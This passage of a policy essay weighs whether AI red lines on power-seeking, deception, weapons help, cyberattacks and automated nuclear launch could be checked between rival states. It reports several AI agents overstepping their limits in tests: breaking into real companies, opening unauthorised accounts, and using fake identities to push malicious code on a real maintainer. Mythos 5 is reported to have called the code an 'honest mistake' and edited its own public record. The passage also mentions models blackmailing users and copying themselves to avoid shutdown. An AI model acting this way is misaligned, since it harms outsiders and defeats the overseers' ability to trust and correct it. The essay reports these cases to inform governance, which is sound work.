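Testing can find attempts to deceive, but a breach of this line requires consistent success, which is almost unobservable by definition. If testers catch a system misleading them, it has shown that it can't do so consistently. If they catch nothing, the system may be honest or very good at deception.

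### Three extra cloud accounts

Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent to analyse a large set of scans by Friday and gives it one cloud computing account. The agent calculates that the account's limits would make it miss the deadline. It opens three more accounts in the hospital's name, pays with the hospital's card and finishes on Thursday.

Whether the agent crossed the power-seeking line is a question of degree. It had one account and now has four, and the line does not specify how many accounts would make the gain undue. A rule against any account that a person has not authorised would be clearer, but the developer could argue that the hospital authorised the accounts when it set the deadline.

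Mutual recognition is no better, because the parties would probably classify the same conduct differently, and small details would change their answers.

| What else the agent did | Its developer | A rival state | An inspector with full records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported the accounts and closed them | Normal work | Possible warning sign | No breach |
| Left them open and told nobody | Untidy work | Breach | Depends on the instructions |
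| Opened them under a false name | A fault to fix | Breach | Probably a breach |
| Left the passwords for other agents to use | A serious incident | Breach | Breach |

The inspector's answers are the most sensible, but they depend on reading the agent's instructions and records. A rival state would not normally see those, or even know that the accounts existed. The cloud provider would see only new accounts with a valid card, and the hospital might notice them when the bill arrived.

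Something like the case in the last row has already happened. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes tests in which one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task. The agent included instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

### The July 2026 test

AISI asked seven models to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks to measure everything the models could do. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs affected real people and organisations.

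In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. After these failed, it targeted an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the code again, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The project never accepted the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

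AISI was partly at fault, because a configuration error in some runs put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. But in other runs, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed.

The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behaviour. A government institute took three days to notice this on its own machines, and a rival state could hardly have done better from abroad. It could have seen the public posts, but it would not have known whether they came from a criminal,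 an intelligence service or a test in Britain.

The Beijing lines fit the incident badly. Mythos 5 deceived people in the ordinary sense, since a fake identity has no honest purpose here. But the deception line covers only deception of a model's designers or regulators, and the maintainer was neither, so the most blatant deception falls outside it. The power-seeking line might cover the fake accounts and the attempt to get malicious code into other people's software, though the attempt failed and the model gained very little. AISI wrote of "autonomy and deception" in August but did not mention power-seeking.

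### Replaying the attack

UK AISI's post *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) returns to the question of what went wrong. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues describe the experiments behind it in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated "personas", and the researchers wanted to know whether it would have stopped if it had had better information.

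During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. Mythos 5's summaries repeated its mistake about the personas. The researchers replaced that language with neutral wording, then added up to 16 clarifications. These indicated or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The researchers resumed the task in a simulation with no internet access so that no replay could harm anyone.

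Mythos 5 continued attacking or preparing to attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it needed only about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real or simulated, and all of them favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. The researchers suspect that training rewarded whatever reasoning let the model finish its task, but they did not have enough information about the training to confirm this.

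If they are right, Mythos 5 may not have planned to mislead its designers, but its reasoning could still mislead them. In an earlier case, one of several break-ins into outside systems during company tests, Anthropic's monitoring software would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate. A red line on deception might cover this if it were based on effect, but probably would not if it were based on intent.

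The evidence about intent is also fragile. It comes from the models' own reasoning and answers, which the researchers had no clear way to verify, and it depended on which question they asked. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models' actions clearly conflicted with their answers.

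The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 8 per cent for Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had described the two models' behaviour in its own tests as "roughly comparable". The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Opus 4.8 reached its memory limit in most runs and might have attacked more often with more memory. But Anthropic still seems to have misjudged how Mythos 5 would behave in this kind of task, perhaps simply because its tests did not cover such tasks.

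Newer Anthropic models attacked in at most 1 per cent of runs. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed. AISI could not rule out that the models had recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. If recognition explains the improvement, Anthropic may be underestimating how likely its newest models are to attack. The red line on deception could then cover those models even if they had never stated anything false. AISI and Anthropic had the same transcripts and could not settle whether recognition was the cause, and a rival government would have much less evidence.

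### Did observers agree?

Nobody seriously disputed what Mythos 5 had done, but descriptions of it varied. In August, AISI described "potentially deceptive behaviours" and said its own test design had partly enabled them. Anthropic, in a statement at the time quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely. By October, after investigating, the company was calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

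Outsiders were similarly divided. In Scientific American, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* presented the case as a growing problem of control. Industry analysts at Constellation Research thought, in *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, that models "don't necessarily go rogue on their own" but that testers can easily set them up to attack.

These observers were less independent than you would expect from their number. The outsiders relied on what AISI published, and AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings while investigating. AISI has been giving METR access to the transcripts for a separate review.

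The observers also had no treaty at stake. If a finding of deception would have released China from an agreement, American officials would have had good reason to prefer Anthropic's August description, and Chinese officials would have quoted its October one.

### The case for keeping both lines

Dropping these lines from every list would still be a mistake. A system that gathered resources and hid what it was doing could defeat the safeguards against all the other dangers. A list without these lines would be easier to enforce, but it would not address the main reason many scientists want red lines.

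Limits on power-seeking and deception can guide evaluation inside a company, where vague wording does much less harm than in an international agreement. The company has the records, can ask its engineers what happened and can quickly improve a definition. A false alarm there leads to an unnecessary investigation, while one between states could end the agreement. National courts handle vague standards such as "reasonable care" in a similar way, by deciding cases until people know roughly what the words mean, but rival states have no shared court to do this.

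Some evaluations of this kind already exist. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues claim by claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe undetected misalignment. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI researchers tested four models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no instances. Neither team had to decide how much power is undue before starting. But UK AISI considers such tests "significantly harder" than tests of ability, so a clean result is weak grounds for certifying a model as safe.

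In Venice, IDAIS proposed that developers submit safety cases to their own governments. This approach suits the red lines on power-seeking and deception better than a treaty between rival states would, because a national regulator can demand the records and decide doubtful cases.

### Banning resistance to shutdown

Rivals might do better with a narrower rule, such as one that no AI system may disable or block a shutdown command. IDAIS (2023) raised this concern before the Beijing list, when it called for immediate shutdown procedures for unsafe AI at a meeting in Oxford.

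This rule does fairly well on all three tests. A system either stops on command or keeps running, and engineers in any country would recognise the difference. An inspector can give the command and watch what happens, without having to work out what the system was trying to achieve. Governments would also have little reason to cheat, since few operators want a system that ignores them.

A system could still get round this rule by putting pressure on the person about to give the shutdown command. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, recall experiments from the previous year in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. A system could also copy itself elsewhere before the command comes, as one did in the Fudan experiments. Drafters could forbid threats and copying too, but the rule would again require some judgement, such as whether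 an agent that warns that stopping now will corrupt a database is stalling or correct.

Shutdown drills can mislead inspectors. A system can fail to stop simply because it has crashed, and one that recognises a drill might stop only for drills. A stricter rule would forbid developers to give any system permission to change its own shutdown mechanism. Inspectors could check those permissions directly, without relying on how the system behaved while they watched.

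But a shutdown rule would not have prevented the July attack. AISI easily stopped the runs once it noticed them, and no agent tried to break out of its test environment or attack the institute's systems. The rule is incomplete, in Altman's terms, because a system can do serious harm while remaining easy to switch off.

A rule about permissions would have covered more cases. It could forbid agents to use any account that a named person has not assigned to them. Mythos 5's fake accounts and the hospital agent's three extra accounts would both be clear breaches. An inspector would only have to compare the accounts assigned with the accounts used. The obvious loophole is a blanket permission to use "any account the task requires", so the rule would have to require a separate approval for each account.

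A narrow substitute for a ban on deception would forbid AI systems from altering or deleting records of their own actions. After someone challenged its code in July, the agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. Saved copies would reveal such a change, whatever the reason for it. But they would not reveal that reasoning was already wrong when it was recorded. For example, an unaltered record of Mythos 5's run would still have described a real maintainer as simulated.

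## Help with weapons of mass destruction and autonomous cyberattacks

The other two lines from Beijing concern acts that governments condemned long before AI could take part in them. Almost every state has renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, and most countries punish people who break into computers. The words "substantially" and "serious" in the IDAIS text make both lines matters of degree, so they need more explanation than lines that simply repeated these prohibitions.

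### A borrowed prohibition

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each have more than 180 members, including the United States and China, and no government openly claims an exception to either. Few other proposed red lines start with as much mutual understanding. American and Chinese officials would each know before negotiating that the other opposes letting an AI system help someone build a nerve-gas bomb.

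The conventions are less clear about work that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. The biological convention permits dangerous microbes in quantities justified by peaceful use, so a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can have the same materials and differ only in their purpose. Help from an AI system is similarly ambiguous, because the answer a medical researcher needs may also be useful to a terrorist.

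The Beijing wording also covers more than the two treaties do. "Weapons of mass destruction" normally includes nuclear weapons, and "actors" normally includes states. Read literally, the line forbids AI systems from helping American or Chinese scientists with their own countries' warheads, which neither government is likely to accept. The line is also too narrow in one respect, because it covers only help with designing a weapon. A group that already has a design may need help with materials, production or delivery, the stages that researchers mostly test.

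### How researchers measure uplift

An uplift study usually compares two groups of people attempting the same task. One group is allowed to use an AI model, and the other usually has only internet access. Graders who don't know which group produced which work score it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

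*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, shows how much depends on what the graders score. Non-experts planned simulated attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. One group used a language model from the start, another worked without it, and a third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. This separated help with creating a plan from help with improving one. Experts then scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

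Some of the plans made with the model contained instructions as good as an expert's. But the researchers counted uplift as "material" only if it was both statistically significant and meaningfully large compared with public tools. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radiation without a nuclear explosion. A model could therefore cross a red line against expert-level instructions without crossing one against substantial help.

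### Written tasks and laboratory work

AI help has its largest effects on work done on paper or on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had no more than half an hour per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them well.

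Laboratory work gave a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

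AI still seems to have helped a little. The group with AI got further on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. After seeing the results, the researchers built a statistical model that pooled the tasks, and used it to estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratory trials. The gap between these two studies would still matter in a negotiation, because a government that wanted a strict limit would cite the factor of four and one that opposed it would cite the laboratory result.

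### One result, two readings

Even the laboratory trial alone can support both optimists and pessimists. The group with AI did no better on the main measure, but so few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a change. The researchers would have needed at least 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had, for a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate. If negotiators had defined "substantially" as doubling a novice's chance of success, the plausible range for a typical task would have included both compliance and a breach.

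Researchers also disagree about why the novices failed. Some took the result as evidence that nobody can learn hands-on skill from a chatbot, but researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and chat records and found that the models themselves had made mistakes. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but only 29 of them went on to try a plan that could work, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

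Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back. The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, developers had replaced the models it tested. A rival that waited for evidence of this quality would always be judging outdated models.

Developers have responded to the uncertainty by treating their models as potentially dangerous. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, its AI Safety Level 3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and two months later OpenAI classified its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology. Neither company claimed proof that its model could help a novice make a weapon. All three major developers have released models with heightened safeguards because testing could not rule this out, according to techUK's summary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.

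*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer test, in which OpenAI checked whether its model could predict the results of 21 experiments that academics had run but not published. The test may show whether a model could guide expert researchers, but it does not measure uplift, because no group of people attempts the same task without the model.

"Could not rule it out" is a good reason for a company to add safeguards, but a poor test of whether someone has crossed an international red line. IDAIS wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, and by that standard every leading model might already be over the line. A developer would find it hard to show that its filters stop the help from reaching anyone, because nine in ten participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, and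 anyone who downloads a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards.

A developer can also change the result by changing what it compares the model with. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices drew up plans with either a new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3, and reports no statistically significant difference. This comparison makes sense for a developer deciding whether to release a model, because holding it back protects nobody if an equally helpful one is already available. But if each new model made a novice 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the model before it, no single increase would look substantial, yet the novice's chance of success would double after four releases.

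*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive a common minimum standard from the companies' different thresholds. For biological weapons, it concluded that the available evidence was too thin to support any numerical threshold.

### A rule for states and a rule for models

The Beijing sentence combines two rules that it would help to separate. The first would forbid any state to use AI to build biological or chemical weapons, and the second would forbid any model to give anyone substantial help with such weapons.

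The rule for states marks a difference in kind rather than degree, and every government would understand it. It adds little to the law, because the conventions already ban these weapons whatever tools a state uses to make them. Its weakness is that violations are hard to observe, especially with biological weapons. Members of the biological convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. Members now send each other annual declarations that nobody checks. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. The chemical convention is stronger because it has its own inspectors, though Syria hid part of its stockpile from them.

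AI makes the biological problem somewhat worse, since satellites cannot detect a scientist consulting a model on a private computer. A weapons programme would still need laboratories and staff, who might reveal it. States also have less reason to cheat than they would on a red line about AI research, because a contagious weapon can easily infect the country that releases it, though this risk did not deter the Soviet Union from cheating.

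The rule for models fails the test of marking a difference in kind, since models differ in how much they help, and that also depends on the user. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that a state programme may gain proportionally less from AI than a beginner would, because it already has experts, but that even a modest improvement could matter more for the state programme. Trials with novices therefore provide little evidence about the danger from state programmes.

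This limit is easier to observe than most capability limits, at least for models that anyone can use. American and Chinese researchers can test each other's public models without permission. They can't test models that the other side keeps inside a laboratory, and neither side can safely publish the plans that test participants produced, so each would have to take part of the other's findings on trust.

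Companies can also monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The wording is careful because a company that sees suspicious questions still has to guess at their purpose. Nobody can monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own machines in the same way.

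Rivals still have one good reason to keep the rule for models, since neither gains if a terrorist gets help. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that scientists at the dialogue's June meeting asked states to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. Governments could act on that by sharing tests and strengthening safeguards, without first agreeing on what "substantially" means.

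### How serious is "serious"?

The Beijing line on cyberattacks forbids systems "able to autonomously execute" attacks, but only attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Negotiators would have to decide whether a system that could empty a bank's accounts crosses the line before it has caused any losses.

They would also need a figure for "serious". A $1 million loss that could ruin a small company would barely affect a large bank. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's and New York's AI laws set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold would exclude almost every cyberattack so far.

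AI companies define their cyber thresholds differently, so these don't settle where a red line should go. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google's. Anthropic has had no cyber threshold since February 2026, when it dropped its cyber category, for which it had never defined a limit.

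They suggest comparing models by expected harm, which is the number of attacks attempted in a year, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage each success causes. The harm a model adds is the total with it minus the total without it. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Cost of each success | Expected harm a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
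| Without the model | 1,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100 million |
| With the model | 2,000 | 3% | $5 million | $300 million |

In this example, the model adds $200 million in harm, assuming anyone can use it through its developer's service. If the developer admitted only vetted customers and this cut the added harm to a tenth, the figure would be $20 million. If publishing the weights doubled the added harm, the figure would be $400 million. The same model could be above or below a $100 million limit, depending on how its developer released it.

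A national regulator could use this method to decide which models need stricter safeguards. Rivals would find it much harder to use as a red line, because each input is an estimate that either side could dispute. Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as illustrative.

### The break-ins of 2026

The Beijing line met its first serious test in 2026, when AI systems entered real companies' computers without permission. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's computers through a previously unknown software flaw. After this was disclosed on 21 July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more break-ins, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

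All three began with an exercise in which a model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.

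Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. It was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. The third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

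In September, Anthropic (2026) added a fourth case to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task. The first search had missed this case, so the company widened its review to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, partly because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had misread the evidence in ways that let them continue. It found no sign that they had hidden their actions, worked with other agents or pursued goals of their own. If the company with all the records needed two months to reach this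 view, rival governments with only a summary could easily disagree about what had happened.

In early August, Meta confirmed a similar break-in. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a configuration error during a test gave one of Meta's models internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service. Meta promised a report but did not say what harm resulted.

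Google's case happened earlier but became public later. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. The models found working credentials for two of the companies in public software repositories and guessed a password for the third. Google confirmed the incident in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it. A Google vice-president said the company had not disclosed it because "the model acted appropriately". Gemini had apparently detected that it was in the wrong systems and taken nothing.

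The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all took place in tests built by the same outside firm, Irregular, so they are weaker evidence of how often AI systems attack outsiders than three independent cases would be. They are more useful as evidence of how hard such attacks are to observe. The two victims that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions, and Google's incident stayed out of the news for four months. Foreign governments learned of these break-ins because companies searched their own records or journalists found out.

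Whether any of these models crossed the Beijing line depends on whether the line limits what a model does or what it is able to do. Nobody has reported serious financial losses, so there was no breach if only outcomes count. If ability counts, there were probably several. Claude got into these systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which could do far more damage at a badly protected hospital. It is also debatable whether the models acted autonomously, since people had told them to attack something, though not the companies they actually attacked.

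### What governments called it

No government appears to have said that any of these break-ins crossed a red line. The joint appeal on the Finnish president's website cites AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems" as a reason for action, but does not use the phrase "red line". Türk, the UN human rights chief, used the phrase in September to ask states to agree on red lines in future.

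The European Commission has gone furthest towards a formal response. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026) says that by mid-October the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI Act.

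An investigation would let officials demand records that the victims never had. But the officials would be deciding whether the companies had met their duties under the Act. The Commission could find a company's containment inadequate without deciding whether its model had done something that no AI system may ever do. The Commission also has leverage over these companies because they sell in Europe, but it would not have that leverage over a foreign military laboratory.

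### Who is behind an AI-run attack?

Company tests leave records that eventually show which model did what, but criminals and spies do not publish theirs, so their attacks are harder to trace to a particular model. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) describes a report in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, or bought access to commercial models from illicit resellers. The agency said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind.

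Both methods deprive investigators of evidence. An open model runs on the attacker's own computer, so no company has a record of the instructions. With resold access, the developer has a record, but the account belongs to someone else.

Tracing an attack to a person or a state was already hard before AI, and under the Beijing line investigators would also have to establish how much the system decided by itself. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a campaign that Google's investigators traced this year. It reports that an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a team of AI agents from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and solved technical problems without an operator. The attack could be called autonomous because nobody supervised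 it, or directed because a person had chosen the method and written the instructions.

States would have reasons to misrepresent whether an attack was autonomous. Under the Beijing line, an attack is a breach only if it is autonomous, so an accused government could say that its officers had been in charge throughout. The same government might prefer to say that the system had acted alone if it were accused under ordinary international law of attacking a neighbour. The victim would see much the same network traffic in either case.

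The evidence usually comes from a party the accused has no reason to trust. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its evidence came largely from its own records of how the attackers had used Claude, and Beijing was unlikely to accept an American AI company's reading of them.

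False alarms are also likely. If another state had traced the UK institute's July attack to its source, it would have had reason to doubt the true explanation.

### Could a narrower cyber rule hold?

A rule that no AI system may enter a computer without its owner's permission would be much clearer than the Beijing line. As with copying, whether a system broke the rule would be a yes-or-no question, so nobody would have to estimate losses or measure autonomy. All the company break-ins of 2026 would count as violations, including Google's. But the rule would also forbid espionage by AI. The United States and China spy on each other's networks, and each would expect the other to continue in secret.

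Governments could protect a short list of targets instead. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed at the United Nations that states should not knowingly damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers whom Western governments later linked to Russia cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. The blackout was obvious, but Russia denied responsibility and faced no serious penalty. Extending the rule to attacks by AI would not make it easier to enforce.

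A duty to report would require less of rivals. Any developer whose AI system entered someone else's computer would have to tell the owner and its own government within a few days, whatever the developer thought of the system's behaviour. Google would have breached this duty by staying silent after May. Companies could still hide an intrusion that the victim had not noticed, but an employee or a journalist might expose them. Governments could share these reports through a channel like the one Trump and Xi agreed to in September.

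## Limits on use: nuclear launch, autonomous weapons, surveillance and impersonation

A state crosses any of the six limits on use in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* by making a decision, so judging whether it has crossed one doesn't require measuring what a model can do. But that decision can leave rivals very little evidence.

### What Biden and Xi affirmed

The campaigners say the United States and China already accept the principle that AI should not be allowed to launch nuclear weapons. They are referring to a meeting in Lima in November 2024, where President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so each knew what the other had said publicly. No other proposed red line has come as close to being recognized by both countries.

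Even so, the leaders affirmed a need and did not promise to act on it. The Global Call makes the agreement sound firmer than it was by reporting that both leaders agreed AI "should never make decisions" about using nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France had made a broader commitment to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" such a decision. "Informing" matters because it covers the systems that warn a president of incoming missiles.

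In December 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communication systems, and asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of those systems. More than 110 states voted for it, and fewer than ten, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. Since the United States had already made a similar commitment, its vote may have had more to do with who sets rules for its arsenal than with any wish to automate it.

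The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further than the two presidents. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he told the Security Council on 24 November that integrating AI with nuclear command systems was "a recipe for catastrophe". American commanders, by contrast, have said they want AI to sort warning data and present options faster, which they could do without breaking anything Biden and Xi affirmed.

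### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a newer understanding in a television interview the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, AsiaOne reports. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include choosing a supply route. But he also described the limit more narrowly, saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

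A nuclear strike is a major military operation, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the reported remarks. His version covers far more than the 2024 statement but sets a weaker requirement. Biden and Xi spoke of human control, but a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it.

The official Chinese account, from Xinhua, differs again, presenting the call for human control as Xi's own view and not mentioning military decisions. In the same account, Xinhua reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so Chinese officials were not avoiding the word "agreed" altogether.

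Xi may well have said at the meeting what Bessent described. But mutual recognition requires each government to know that the other accepts the limit, and an American minister's interview does little to commit China. If an American officer accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding, Chinese officials could truthfully reply that their published account contained no such rule.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" is even less reliable. BigGo Finance attributes it to an interview Trump gave to NBC, in which he also said that he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Trump saying only that the two leaders agreed guardrails were good. BigGo's article converts its dollar figures into yen, so the quotation may have been translated into Japanese and back into English. Trump did not name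 a specific guardrail in either version.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three signed a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Reagan and Gorbachev used the same words in 1985. The two sentences on nuclear war that Croucher quotes do not mention AI. They promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but give no date for it. Reuters reports that Putin said nobody would have to comply with the declaration.

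That dialogue would be a good place to settle what human control over a launch means, because it would include Russia. Negotiators would have little to build on, since the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February and its inspections had stopped years earlier.

### A crossing that nobody would see

The red line against automated nuclear launch stands out because using nuclear weapons at all is already taboo. It also marks a difference in kind, at least in the extreme case where a machine launches with no human involved. Officials in any nuclear-armed state would understand it without a definition.

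But it would be very hard to detect when a government had crossed this line, unlike when it had set off a nuclear explosion, because it could hand the launch decision to software without moving a missile. Satellites can photograph silos but cannot show whether a person has to give the order to fire. Even after a launch, the country attacked could not tell whether a human or a machine had given the order.

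The Soviet Union came close to this line in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If Soviet leaders switched it on in a crisis, and it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, it would pass launch authority to a few duty officers in a bunker. Its designers had considered a version without the officers. The Western public learned about Perimeter only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

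Inspection would not help much either. A foreign inspector would have to examine a state's most secret system, and might learn how to disable it. The host could show a version that required human approval, then change the software after the visit.

In the repeated game described earlier, a red line with no chance of detection holds only if a state gains no more by secretly crossing it than by respecting it. Most limits on AI fail this condition, but a ban on automated nuclear launch may meet it. A leader who automated the launch decision would lose personal control over the use of nuclear weapons, and a mistaken launch could bring retaliation that destroyed the country. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would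 involve far more than the five missiles on his screen.

The gain from automating launch decisions would be small, too. The United States and Russia keep missiles on submarines that would survive a surprise attack, so neither has to answer within seconds. Keeping a human in charge also makes sense for each country even if its rival doesn't do the same.

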